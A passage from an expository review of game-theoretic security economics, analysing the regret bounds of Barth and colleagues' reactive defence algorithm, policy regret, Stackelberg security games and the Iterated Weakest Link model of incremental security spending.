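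The standard theory supports the order of the bound. *Prediction Learning and Games* bounds the regret by 2√((T/2)·ln n) + √(ln n / 8) for a step size that falls as √(8 ln n / t), so not knowing the length of the game in advance doubles the leading term. Harvey and colleagues cite a smaller bound, √(t ln n), for a different step size.

These results assume that the learner knows all the options and that her step size never rises. However, the step size in Algorithm 1 can rise when the defender discovers an edge. In the three-attack example, the multiplier went from 1 in round 2 to 1.68 in round 3.

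The usual proof can be extended to allow for this. Let G(e) be the number of attacks on edge e so far, divided by w(e), and let η be the natural logarithm of the current multiplier. Consider the learner who knows all n edges but uses the multipliers of Algorithm 1, and define

Φ = (1/η)·ln(average of e^(η·G(e)) over all n edges).

1. In each round, the attacker's cost divided by B is at least the rise in Φ during that round, less η/8. This follows from an inequality of Hoeffding's that the textbook proof also uses.
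2. At the end, Φ is at least the total cost the best fixed defence would have imposed, divided by B, less (ln n)/η.
3. Between rounds, η changes. If it falls, Φ cannot rise, so the learner's guarantee does not suffer. If it rises from η to η′, Φ grows by at most ln n·(1/η − 1/η′), and the learner's guarantee weakens by that amount.

Adding these up over the game gives 1/η its total increase, which is largest if the defender knows only two edges for most of the time. (While she knows only one, her step size makes no difference, because her whole budget is on that edge.) With the loss from hidden edges included, the total gap in profit is at most

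B·[ln n·√(T / (2 ln 2)) + √(T ln n / 8) + (ln n)/2 + u].

When divided by T, this bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But it grows with ln n instead of √(ln n), so the guarantee depends more heavily on the number of edges than Theorem 1 suggests. For the two-edge sequence above, the bound allows a gap of 29.3B, close to the actual 27B.

| Gap per round with ten edges of surface 1 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
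|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 as published | 0.14B | 0.037B |
| Theorem 1 with the 1996 constant of Freund and Schapire | 0.25B | 0.071B |
| Bound that allows for hidden edges and a changing multiplier | 0.27B | 0.081B |

The published figures are about half of what the proof can support. After 1,000 rounds of attacks spread evenly over ten edges, the defender is guaranteed that the attacker pays at least 0.019B a round, not 0.063B.

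Barth and colleagues repeat their original claim word for word in the abstract of the 2012 journal version. Rubinstein summarises the same result for profit and ROA in the abstract of his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*. Neither abstract mentions a correction to the proof.

### From profit to return on attack

Theorem 3 concerns the ratio of two ROAs. The payoffs cancel again, so the ratio is the attacker's total cost against the fixed defence divided by his total cost against Algorithm 1. This ratio gets close to 1 if the costs grow faster than the gap between them, so the proof only needs to show that they do.

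Let W be the total surface of the edges that leave the start. Every attack crosses one of these edges and may stop there. If the defender spends her whole budget on them in proportion to their surfaces, every attack costs at least B/W. The best fixed defence therefore imposes a total cost of at least BT/W. In the hospital example, with a budget of 9 and entrances of total surface 3, the bound is 3 per attack, the same as the cost of crossing the perimeter.

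The gap in total cost grows only in proportion to √T. Once it is smaller than α/(1 + α) of the fixed defence's total, the ratio is at most 1 + α. Theorem 3 guarantees this for any α above zero when

T ≥ [(13/√2)·(1 + 1/α)·W]²·ln n.

With two edges of surface 1 leaving the start, this formula requires about 28,000 rounds for the attacker's ROA to be at most 10% higher than against the best fixed defence. With ten such edges, it requires about 2.4 million.

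These constants are very loose. Applying the corrected profit bound directly gives the same 10% guarantee after about 435 rounds with two edges and 76,000 with ten. Because of this slack, the published horizon in Theorem 3 remains valid for any graph with fewer than e^100 edges, which covers every real system, even though the corrected profit bound is larger than Theorem 1's. The slack also makes up for an error in the proof of Theorem 3, where the leading term of the profit bound is mistakenly reduced from B·√(T ln n / 2) to (B/2)·√(T ln n).

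Each round is one attack, so whether the guarantee is useful depends on how often attacks happen. A payment company that faces 5,000 fraud attempts a day would reach 76,000 rounds in about two weeks. A firm with ten serious intrusions a year would need 7,600 years, or 43 years if it had only two edges to defend. These are worst cases, though. If all the attacks use one edge, Algorithm 1 has its whole budget there from the second attack and loses only the cost of the first.

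In the paper's introduction and in the conference version, Barth and colleagues describe a sufficiently long game as "at least Ω(1/ε)" rounds, meaning a number that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess in the ratio. Their theorem and their lower bound both give order 1/ε², which is considerably larger for small ε. With two edges, cutting the permitted excess from 10% to 1% raises the number of rounds from 435 to about 32,000 under the corrected bound, whereas growth in proportion to 1/ε would give about 4,350.

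### Why no reactive rule can do much better

Barth and colleagues show that the order 1/ε² is unavoidable by applying the coin-tossing argument from online learning theory to two parallel edges, each with surface 1, and a budget of 1. The attacker tosses a fair coin in every round to pick an edge, so the defender cannot predict his next choice from past attacks. However she divides the budget, his average cost is at most 1/2 per round, or T/2 over T rounds.

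Chance will have favoured one of the edges by the end, since in a long run of fair tosses the more frequent side comes up about T/2 + 0.4√T times on average. The best fixed defence, chosen in hindsight, puts the whole budget on that edge. After 100 rounds it imposes a cost of about 54 against the reactive defender's 50, and after 10,000 rounds about 5,040 against 5,000. The ratio is about 1 + 0.8/√T, so no reactive rule can guarantee an excess of 10% or less in fewer than about 64 rounds. For small α, the required number of rounds grows as 1/α², as in Theorem 3. Barth and colleagues add that a similar argument works for any number of edges n, so for each n there is some graph on which Algorithm 1 is optimal up to constant factors.

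They take this as a sign that the best fixed defence is not an unreasonably weak standard. In this example it is a very strong one, because choosing it requires knowing which way the coin will mostly fall. A planner who has to commit before the first toss collects T/2 on average, the same as a reactive defender who spends her whole budget. The lower bound therefore applies to the comparison with hindsight and does not show that planning beats reacting against random attacks.

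### Cases where reacting wins

Algorithm 1 can also beat a planner, if she has the wrong idea of the attacker. Barth and colleagues give three kinds of example.

In the first kind, the planner doesn't know what the attacker wants. Suppose ten edges of equal surface lead from the start to ten servers, only one of which holds anything of value. A planner who can't tell the servers apart has little choice but to split her budget B evenly, so the attacker pays B/10 for each visit to the valuable server. If she knew which server was valuable, he would pay B. Her ignorance therefore makes the ROA ten times as high, and the factor grows with the number of servers. Algorithm 1 learns the location from the first attack. If the attacker goes to the valuable server 100 times, he pays 99B, compared with 10B against the uninformed planner and 100B against the informed one.

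In the second kind, the planner knows the rewards but misjudges how the attacker weighs them against his costs. The figures in the paper fit a graph with two edges of surface 1 from the start to targets worth 1 and 10, and a budget of 9. If the planner thinks the attacker maximizes profit, she spends all 9 on the edge to the richer target, which leaves him a profit of 1 either way. But if he maximizes ROA instead, he can take the smaller reward at no cost, for an infinite return. The best allocation against him puts about 0.82 on the edge to the poorer target and 8.18 on the edge to the richer one, which limits his ROA to 1.22.

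The defender can run Algorithm 1 without knowing whether the attacker maximises profit or ROA. A profit-maximising attacker always finds the richer target at least as attractive as the poorer one, so his attacks lead the algorithm to move nearly the whole defence budget there. An ROA-maximising attacker turns to the poorer target whenever its share of the budget falls below one eleventh, and his attacks bring that share back up.

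The third kind involves attackers who do not make the best choice. Barth and colleagues imagine a software vendor that finds five equally severe vulnerabilities by fuzzing (feeding a program many malformed inputs to see what breaks). A planner who expects a perfectly informed attacker would divide her budget equally among the five. If attackers know of only one, she spends four fifths of it on attacks that never occur, while a reactive defender concentrates on the one attackers use. Attackers may also misjudge the defence. In another of their examples, an intruder attacks computers in the human resources department without realising that the sales department's customer database is lightly defended and would give a better return.

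Freund and Schapire made the same point about games in general in 1996. Relying on the minimax strategy can be a problem because the player may not know the game, may find it too large to solve, or may face an opponent who is not trying to do the most damage. A learner can exploit such an opponent's mistakes. Even against the most hostile opponent, her average loss exceeds the value of the game by no more than her regret. In the security game, even an attacker who always finds the cheapest path therefore cannot push his average cost below the minimax level by more than the gap in the profit bound.

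These examples are all constructed, and in each one the planner has a false belief or no information while the reactive defender sees every attack accurately. They show that a planner's advantage depends on the quality of her forecasts, as in Gordon and colleagues' example of the security consultants. They do not show how often planners are wrong in practice.

### Extensions

The proofs use very little of the graph's structure. They need only a list of items the defender can spend on and, for each attack, a number between 0 and 1 for each item that measures how much a unit of budget there would have cost the attacker. The theorems therefore extend to Horn clauses, where rules without conditions take the place of the edges that leave the start. The bounds depend only on the number of rules, even when the number of possible attacks is enormous.

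The same reasoning applies to several uncoordinated attackers. Their combined attack is not a single path through the graph, but the proofs do not require it to be one.

Barth and colleagues also consider a planner who can revise her allocation a fixed number of times. They say a simple application of Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's 1998 work on tracking the best option shows that their results stay qualitatively the same, but they omit the details for lack of space.

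This extension needs a different algorithm. Suppose attackers use e1 in the first 500 rounds and e2 in the next 500. A planner who moves her whole budget from e1 to e2 after round 500 charges them 1,000B. Algorithm 1 charges about 499B in the first half but only about 19B in the second, because the 500 old attacks keep most of the budget on e1 until almost the end. The theorems allow this because they compare Algorithm 1 with fixed allocations, and any fixed allocation would have charged only 500B.

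### Advice to security managers

Barth and colleagues draw three practical recommendations for chief information security officers.

- Use monitoring tools that detect and analyse attacks on the enterprise, so that effort goes into stopping real attacks.
- Make the security organisation more agile, for instance by building a testing laboratory that lets it release patches quickly once attackers are exploiting a flaw.
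- Avoid overreacting to the latest attack. Consider all previous attacks, but discount older ones exponentially.

The first two pieces of advice would help a real organisation meet the model's assumptions. It needs good monitoring to come close to seeing every attack path, and it must be able to change priorities quickly to move its budget as freely as the defender in the theorems. Barth and colleagues limit their advice to the parts of an enterprise where the budget is liquid and no single loss is catastrophic.

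The third matches the theorems only in part. They support the warning against overreaction, since the guarantee depends on a multiplier that shrinks as attacks accumulate. They do not support discounting old attacks, which Algorithm 1 does not do. A defender who discounts by a constant factor never stops making sizeable adjustments, so her average regret against a fixed defence may not shrink to zero. But she would recover much sooner when attackers move permanently from e1 to e2, as in the example of the planner who revises once. Discounting is therefore sensible advice when attackers change their habits, but it rests on an extension that Barth and colleagues mention without proof, not on Theorems 1 and 3.

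## What a comparison with the best fixed defence leaves out

Theorems 1 and 3 compare the reactive defender with a planner who chooses her allocation with full hindsight, which makes the comparison demanding. But it is also lenient in one way, because the planner faces exactly the same attacks, and real attackers might have behaved differently against a different defence.

### A ceiling on the attacker's profit

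Let V be the most an attacker can earn from one attack against the minimax defence, the allocation that makes this maximum as small as possible. Let r be the gap per round that the profit theorem allows. Then for any series of attacks,

average profit against Algorithm 1 ≤ average profit against the minimax defence + r

≤ V + r.

The first line applies the theorem to one particular fixed allocation. The second follows because no single attack earns more than V against that allocation. The bound holds even if the attacker watches the defender and adapts. Algorithm 1 uses no randomness, so adapting only produces another series of attacks, and the theorem covers every series.

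In the earlier example with two targets worth 1 and 10 and a budget of 9, V is 1. After 10,000 rounds, the corrected bound gives r of about 0.08, so the attacker's average profit is at most 1.08, even though the defender began without knowing the edges or the rewards. The same reasoning works for return on attack (ROA). If the minimax defence limits every attack to an ROA of ρ, then by Theorem 3 the attacker's overall ROA against the learner is at most (1 + α)ρ once the game is long enough.

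### Attacks that another defence would have prevented

Barth and colleagues compare the reactive and fixed defences against the same list of attacks, so their comparison leaves out any benefit from a fixed defence making an attacker give up.

Suppose two edges of surface 1 lead to two targets, each worth B/2 to the attacker. If the defender splits her budget B evenly from the first day, every attack costs B/2 and makes no profit. Against Algorithm 1, the attacker makes two free attacks, one on each edge, and the defender then splits her budget evenly. He can still profit after that by attacking e1 for no gain, which draws budget towards e1, and then attacking e2 at a discount. In round 4, for example, he pays 0.386B for a target worth 0.5B.

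The discount shrinks as the defender's multiplier falls, but it never disappears. The attacker's total profit is about 29B after 10,000 attacks and about 294B after a million, so it grows in proportion to √T. By the standard of the theorem this is a good result for the defender, since 29B is only 0.6% of the 5,000B the attacker collected. But an attacker who faced the even split from the start would have had no reason to make any of those 10,000 attacks. If the organisation also loses something with each attack, such as a day to repairs, its losses grow in proportion to T, not √T.

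This objection is weaker when the fixed defence leaves a clear margin. If each target is worth 0.49B, every attack on the even split loses 0.01B. The attacker's trick against Algorithm 1 then pays only until about the 200th attack, and he ends with a profit of a little over 2B. With a margin of 0.001B, it pays until about the 21,000th. In general, the number of attacks it takes to discourage him grows as the inverse square of the margin. The corrected profit bound is weaker but covers every strategy, including better ones than this trick. With a margin of 0.01B, it guarantees that any series of more than about 8,100 attacks loses money. An attacker who never accepts a loss now for a gain later would stop after the two free attacks.

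So Algorithm 1 eventually discourages attackers who want a profit, if some fixed defence would make every attack unprofitable. The planner has the advantage of discouraging them before the first attack. ROA can't measure this advantage, because an attacker who never attacks has zero payoff and zero cost, which leaves the ratio undefined.

### The defender's own losses

The 2010 comparison also leaves out the harm attacks do. Cremonini and Martini warn against equating the attacker's gain with the victim's loss. Their warning applies here because a defender can sometimes steer attackers towards the things whose loss would harm her least.

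Suppose a firm has two databases that would sell for the same price, B, on the black market. Replacing the first costs the firm 1 unit, but losing the second stops production and costs 100. The edge leading to each has surface 1. A planner who knows all this puts 49% of the budget on the first and 51% on the second. An attacker who picks the target that costs less to attack always chooses the first, so 1,000 attacks cost the firm 1,000 units.

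Against Algorithm 1, the same attacker alternates between the databases, because attacking one makes the other cheaper to attack. The thousand attacks cost the firm 50,500 units. The attacker's average profit is about 0.509B an attack, compared with 0.51B against the planner. The reactive defender therefore does slightly better by the theorem's measure, even though the firm loses about fifty times as much as it does with the planner.

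### Policy regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed a measure that takes the opponent's reactions into account. The paper pointed out that ordinary regret compares the player with an impossible alternative, in which she makes different moves but the opponent still reacts to her original ones. A player can even have low regret while losing heavily every round, if she finds a move that provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad. Any fixed choice would then have done just as badly on the same losses.

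They define policy regret by letting the opponent react to the alternative:

policy regret = (the player's total loss) − (the total loss of the best fixed choice, had she made it in every round and the opponent reacted to it).

The two measures agree when the opponent ignores what the player does, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose a gang probes a firm that has one edge of surface 1 leading to a target worth 2B. The gang leaves for good if its first attack costs it anything, and returns every round if that attack is free. Algorithm 1 always spends nothing in round 1, so the gang makes 2B, returns every round and makes B from each later attack, for a total of (T + 1)B after T rounds. If a planner had put her budget on the edge from the start, the gang would have attacked once and made B. The algorithm's policy regret is therefore TB, while the gap that Theorem 1 measures is only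 B, the extra profit from the undefended first round.

A different starting defence would not solve the general problem. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learning rule, some opponent can make the rule's policy regret grow in proportion to T. The opponent picks a first move that the player has some chance of making. If she makes it, the opponent punishes her in every later round, whatever she learns afterwards. Otherwise, the opponent never punishes her.

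The result changes if the opponent has a limited memory and reacts only to the player's last m choices. The player can then hold each choice for a block of τ rounds, average the losses over the block and treat that average as the result of a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the opponent's reaction to earlier choices. If her ordinary regret after J rounds is at most R(J), her policy regret is at most

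τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks give the learner fewer chances to update, while shorter blocks are affected more by the opponent's reactions to earlier blocks. For a learner whose ordinary regret over J blocks grows as √J, blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds are a good compromise and give a total policy regret of order T^(2/3). In a game of a million rounds against an opponent who remembers ten, blocks of 100 rounds guarantee an average policy regret of at most 0.11 per round. Without blocks, the same learner's average ordinary regret would be 0.001.

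The blocks suggest that a security manager should judge an allocation only after it has been in place long enough for attackers to notice it and respond. Algorithm 1 changes its allocation after almost every attack, so it can't measure which attacks a particular allocation would have discouraged.

Policy regret also depends on the attacker's motives. If he always chooses the most profitable attack against the current allocation, no fixed allocation would hold his average profit below V. Algorithm 1 holds it to V + r, so its policy regret, measured in his profit, is no larger than its ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result: if both players use no-regret rules whose choices don't depend too much on the last few rounds, such as multiplicative weights, each player also has low policy regret. Large policy regret in profit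 therefore requires an attacker who bears grudges, keeps habits or acts on old information. Policy regret measured in the defender's own losses can be large even against a rational profit-seeker, as the example of the two databases shows.

In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2011) studied an intermediate case for audits, in which an opponent adapts to the defender within a window of k rounds, like a temporary employee who stays for k audit cycles before being replaced. Their measure, k-adaptive regret, compares the defender with the best alternative strategy against an opponent who would have adapted to that strategy within each window. They also show that when the defender has imperfect information, no efficient algorithm can keep k-adaptive regret low relative to fixed strategies unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems,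 are the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different.

### How an opponent can exploit a learner

A defender who tries to repair the 2010 measure by learning from her own losses instead of the attacker's costs would lose a protection that the 2010 game has. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an opponent can gain if he knows that the other player uses a no-regret rule.

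The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy, which may be random, and letting the other player choose her best response to it. An opponent can always earn nearly this much per round from a no-regret learner, because she eventually learns the best response to whatever strategy he keeps playing. Sometimes he can earn more.

In their example game, the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first, then the learner's. One payoff is a small positive number, set here to 0.1.

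| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. He can earn a positive payoff only if the learner plays Right while he plays Bottom more than half the time, but when he plays Bottom that often, her best response is Middle.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the option with the best total so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Left earns her 0.1 each time, so she plays Left, and after those rounds Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. Then he switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, but Middle's total doesn't reach Right's until the end of the game. She therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and he earns 2 in each of them, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game. Her own total is 0, the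 same as if she had played Right or Middle in every round, so she has no regret.

In a long game, multiplicative weights behaves almost like this learner, because it gives nearly all its weight to the option with the best record. Deng and colleagues call such rules mean-based and prove that the trick works against all of them. The opponent uses the first phase to give Middle, the option that would hurt him later, a bad record. In security, an attacker might stage low-effort attacks that make a countermeasure look useless before he mounts the attack it would have stopped.

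This trick can't work in the 2010 profit game, because the game is zero-sum if the defender aims to minimise the attacker's profit. The defender scores her allocations by the costs they impose, not by profit, but her regret is the same either way because the attacker's payoffs cancel when regret is calculated. Deng and colleagues prove that in a game where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, nobody can earn more than the Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner, apart from a term that becomes negligible per round. The ceiling V + r comes from the same argument applied to the security game.

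The protection applies only to the attacker's profit. When the defender learns from her own losses, her payoffs and the attacker's no longer have a constant sum, as in the two-database example. She is still safe if she has only two options. With more, she can protect herself by using a rule with no swap regret, which means that she could not have gained much by replacing one option with another every time she used it. In the example, she would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in every round where she played Right, so her swap regret is large even though her ordinary regret is zero.

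A no-swap-regret rule stops the opponent from earning more than his Stackelberg value, but the defender might still do better by not learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies games where both players use such rules. It shows that in almost every game without a stable pair of fixed moves, at least one player would do significantly better by committing to her own Stackelberg strategy. Security games often lack such a pair, because the attacker wants to strike where the guard is absent and the guard wants to be where the attacker strikes.

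This favours planning, but only for a planner who knows the game well enough to work out the strategy. She can sometimes find it by experimenting on the other player, but Brown and colleagues give games in which, against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of options. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) also studies how to lead a learning opponent to the Stackelberg outcome. It measures success by Stackelberg regret, which compares a player's earnings with what her best fixed strategy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it optimally.

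### Learning a guard schedule

Work on physical security gives the defender a similar goal. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards commits to a random schedule for guarding possible targets. The attacker studies the schedule and strikes where he expects to gain most. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police have used algorithms to compute such schedules, but the algorithms need the attacker's preferences as input.

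*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) lets the defender learn instead. In each round, an attacker of one of k known types sees her schedule and attacks the target that suits him best. She doesn't know the order in which the types will come. The paper compares her results with those of the best fixed schedule against the same sequence of attackers. Those attackers might choose different targets under a different schedule, so the comparison includes the effect of a schedule on where they strike.

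Learning is harder when attackers respond to the defence, because a small change in the allocation can make one of them switch targets. In the 2010 game, such a change alters the cost of a given attack only slightly. In the example of the two databases, where attackers do respond, moving the split from 49:51 to 51:49 raises the loss per attack from 1 to 100. Balcan and colleagues deal with these jumps by dividing the possible schedules into regions within which every type of attacker keeps the same target. The defender's payoff changes smoothly inside a region, so one of the region's corners is at least nearly as good as any other point in it. There are finitely many corners, so she can run an ordinary no-regret rule with the corners as her options.

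If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, her total regret over T rounds, with n targets and k attacker types, is of order √(T·n²k·log(nk)). If she sees only which target was hit, it is of order T^(2/3)·nk·log^(1/3)(nk), and she must occasionally choose schedules to learn about the mix of attackers, even if they protect the targets badly. Average regret per round shrinks towards zero in both cases, but slowly. With ten targets, five types and a leading constant of 1 in each expression, it falls to 0.1 after about 200,000 rounds in the first case and about 490 million in the second, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1.

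She also needs a list of attacker types in advance, and Balcan and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary. In their counterexample, one guard divides her time between two valuable targets, and each attacker will strike a third, harmless target if the guard's share of time at the first lies within a certain interval. Each new attacker's interval is either the upper or the lower half of the previous one, with equal odds. The defender guesses the wrong half in about every second round, for a loss of about T/2 over T rounds. Because the intervals are nested, one fixed schedule would, in hindsight, always have sent every attacker to the harmless target. The 2010 defender needs no such list, but her guarantee ignores how attackers would have responded to other defences.

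Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, designed a rule for a defender who knows nothing about the attackers or even her own payoffs and sees only what happens at the targets she guards. They assume that the attacker can't see her choice for the current round. Her regret over T rounds grows as √T, but like Barth and colleagues they hold the attacks fixed when they compare her with the best fixed defence. The harm that an attack would do at an unguarded target therefore cancels out of the comparison, much as the attacker's payoff does in the 2010 paper.

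They also compare her with an ideal defender who sees each attack before placing the guards. With k guards and n targets, and no constraints on where the guards can go, the rule earns at least k/n of the ideal defender's reward, minus a term that grows as √T. This is a weak guarantee, because a defender who picked her targets at random would also earn k/n of the ideal defender's reward on average. They have a stronger result for zero-sum games, where the average payoff approaches the minimax value if both sides use the rule.

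Xu and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 100 targets, 10 guards and five kinds of attacker, from one who strikes at random to one who responds optimally to the defender's past schedules. Within 1,000 rounds its average regret fell towards zero against all five. An older learning rule failed to converge against two of them. A method that modelled attackers from their payoffs and past attack records did slightly better than the new rule against two kinds of attacker, and slightly worse against the one who responded optimally to past schedules. This suggests prior knowledge helps less than one might expect, but the published curves come from a single randomly generated game. Two of the five attackers adjusted to the defender's past schedules, but the regret measure holds the attacks fixed, so it doesn't count how they would have responded to a different defence.

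*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also considers attackers who respond to the defender's policy. A principal pays agents according to the types they report and audits some of the reports. She doesn't know how common each type is, and the mix may change every round. With m types, the method narrows the possible audit policies to about m² and runs a standard no-regret rule on those. It measures regret against the audit policy that would have been best in hindsight, given how the agents would have responded to it. As in the work of Balcan and colleagues, the learner doesn't need to know in advance which opponents she will meet, but she has to know what kinds there are.

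## When budgets are fixed, attacks are hidden or one loss is fatal

Barth and colleagues say reacting can match planning if the defender can move her budget without penalty, can survive a number of attacks, and sees every attack, for instance through an intrusion detection system. Many organisations meet none of these conditions fully, though they usually meet each in part. For example, a firm might be able to reassign staff at some cost, notice some break-ins late, and have one or two assets whose loss would put it out of business.

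### What it costs to move the budget

Moving people from one job to another takes training and time, which the theorems don't account for. How much this matters depends on how much of the budget the learning rule moves.

Take a defender who knows all N edges and uses the constant multiplier F = 1 + √(2 ln N / T). An attack multiplies the weight of each edge on its path by at most F, as long as every surface is at least 1. An edge's share of the budget therefore grows by at most a factor of F. Since the shares add up to 1, no more than a fraction F − 1 of the budget changes place in one round. Over T rounds, the total is at most

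T·B·(F − 1) = B√(2T ln N).

The true total is smaller, because an edge with share p gains only about p(1 − p)(F − 1), which is at most a quarter of F − 1. Algorithm 1 moves more than this because it starts with a larger multiplier and may move as much as B each time it discovers an edge. In a long game, its total still stays below B√(2T ln N).

With ten edges and 1,000 rounds, the limit is 68B. If attackers alternated between two edges, a team that always moved its whole budget to the latest target would move about 1,000B.

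If a tenth of any money the defender moves sits idle for one round, she loses the use of at most 6.8B over the 1,000 rounds, or 0.0068B a round. The corrected profit bound allowed a gap of 0.081B a round, so the guarantee worsens by less than a tenth. If all the money she moved sat idle for a round, the gap would nearly double to 0.149B. It would still shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so the main result would hold.

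A fixed fee for each change, such as for a formal approval, is a bigger problem because Algorithm 1 changes the allocation so often. The defender can pay it less often by holding each allocation for a block of rounds, as in the method for limiting policy regret. Blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds again keep the total gap, including fees, at order T^(2/3), so the average gap still shrinks, but more slowly.

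### Money that cannot come back

The result fails if the defender can spend her budget only once. Suppose two edges of surface 1 lead to a target, and money she puts on an edge protects it for the rest of the game but can't be moved. Attackers use one of the edges, e1, for the first third of the game and then look at how she has spent her budget.

- If she has put half her budget or less on e1, they go on using it. The best fixed defence would have had all of B there. She has already fallen short by at least B/2 in each of T/3 rounds, a total of BT/6.
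- If she has put more than half on e1, they switch to e2 for the remaining 2T/3 rounds. The best fixed defence has all of B on e2 and imposes a total cost of 2BT/3. If she has x on e1, she imposes at most xT/3 + (B − x)·2T/3, which is xT/3 less. Since x is more than B/2, the gap is again more than BT/6.

No reactive rule can therefore guarantee an average gap below B/6, however long the game lasts. A planner who commits her money on the first day can also choose badly, because nobody knows in advance which edge attackers will use. The reactive defender's guarantee depended on her ability to correct mistakes, which she has now lost.

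### The Iterated Weakest Link

Most security spending falls between these extremes. A firm can add a defence later, but it pays for the change. Böhme and Moore (2010) summarise the Iterated Weakest Link, a model of this case that they first presented at a workshop in 2009.

The defender owns an asset that earns a return in every round. There are n possible threats to it, and she can buy a defence against each one. She knows roughly what each threat would cost an attacker, and she ranks them from cheapest to dearest:

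expected cost of threat i = (expected cost of threat 1) + (i − 1)·Δx.

The step Δx is called the attack gradient. The true cost of each threat differs from the expected cost by a random error with standard deviation σ, which measures her uncertainty. The attacker knows the true costs. In each round, he picks the cheapest threat she has not defended against, and attacks if his gain is greater than his cost. She can then accept the loss, give up the asset or add a defence against the threat he has revealed.

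In the published example, the asset is worth $1,000,000, a successful attack takes $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The cheapest has an expected cost to the attacker of $15,000, and each further threat costs $1,000 more. If the defender is certain of the costs, she defends against the first eleven threats, because the eleventh costs the attacker exactly what he would gain. If she stopped at ten, he would use the eleventh.

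Böhme and Moore compare a static defender, who chooses defences once, with a dynamic one, who can add more later. Their figures are consistent with a price of $1,000 a round for each defence, plus $100 for every pair of defences because they interfere with each other. The cost per round below is spending plus losses, calculated from their published returns.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Static: defences | Static: rounds with an attack | Static: cost per round | Dynamic: defences at the start | Dynamic: rounds with an attack | Dynamic: cost per round |
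|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 11 | 0% | $16,500 | 11 | 0% | $16,500 |
| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | $19,200 | 9 | 6.1% | $16,900 |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | $25,000 | 7 | 15.7% | $19,500 |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | $25,000 | 3 | 32.7% | $22,300 |

When uncertainty is low, the static defender buys an extra defence as insurance. When it is high, she can't tell which defences are worth buying, so she buys none and suffers an attack in every round. The dynamic defender starts with fewer defences and adds others when attacks show that she needs them. At σ = $1,000 she suffers more than twice as many attacks as the static defender, but her total cost is lower. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches in the news may result from a sensible strategy, though they note that the model counts only the defender's own costs. If a breach also harms her customers, waiting for attacks before adding defences may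 be good for her but bad for the public.

British payment cards are their example of attackers moving from one weak link to the next. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals went on cloning British cards but used the clones at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and fraud on purchases made without presenting the card rose well above the banks' forecasts. The banks had expected shop fraud to fall, but not that criminals would change their methods so quickly. Many banks then began issuing devices that verify PINs for online payments.

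### When changing the defence later is expensive

In Böhme and Moore's model, the dynamic defender pays a sunk cost whenever she changes her defences during the game. They find that this cost leads her to buy more defences at the start if her uncertainty is moderate.

Suppose a defence costs $1,000 a round for 25 rounds, and a threat turns out to be real with probability p. Buying the defence now costs $25,000. If the defender waits and the threat is real, she loses $25,000 in the first round and then pays $24,000 for the defence over the remaining rounds. Waiting therefore costs p × $49,000 on average, which is cheaper than buying now if p is below 51%. If adding the defence later also costs a one-off $25,000, waiting costs p × $74,000 on average and is cheaper only if p is below 34%.

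In Gordon and colleagues' example of the security consultants, waiting was more attractive because the firm could not recover the consultants' fee. The two results are compatible because a firm loses that fee if it hires the consultants too early and finds it didn't need them, but pays the charge for changing defences if it waits. Whether irreversible spending favours planning or reacting therefore depends on whether it makes buying too early or waiting too long more expensive.

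*The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) extends the model to the period before a firm releases its software. Design reviews and code tests reduce the defender's uncertainty and make the remaining flaws harder to exploit. Fixing a fault early is also cheaper. The paper cites a NASA survey in which fixing a fault in operation costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage.

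Their formula for the attack gradient, in thousands of dollars, is

Δx = √(1 + 0.6 × reviews + 0.3 × tests),

where 0.6 and 0.3 are assumed success rates. With 8 reviews and 24 tests, Δx is √13, or about 3.6. The first four threats then cost the attacker $15,000, $18,600, $22,200 and $25,800, so only three are worth his while and the defender needs three defences at release instead of eleven. The eleven already assumed that she knew every cost exactly, so the steeper gradient explains the whole reduction. Heitzenrater and colleagues chose the square root to give diminishing returns and did not estimate it from data. They also left sunk costs out. The example therefore shows how work before release could pay for itself, but the size of the saving is an assumption.

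### Attacks that come to light late or not at all

The defender in the 2010 model learns of each attack immediately, but *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games* cites a 2017 study that found organisations took an average of 191 days to detect a data breach. The attacker usually knows which machines he controls, but the defender may not.

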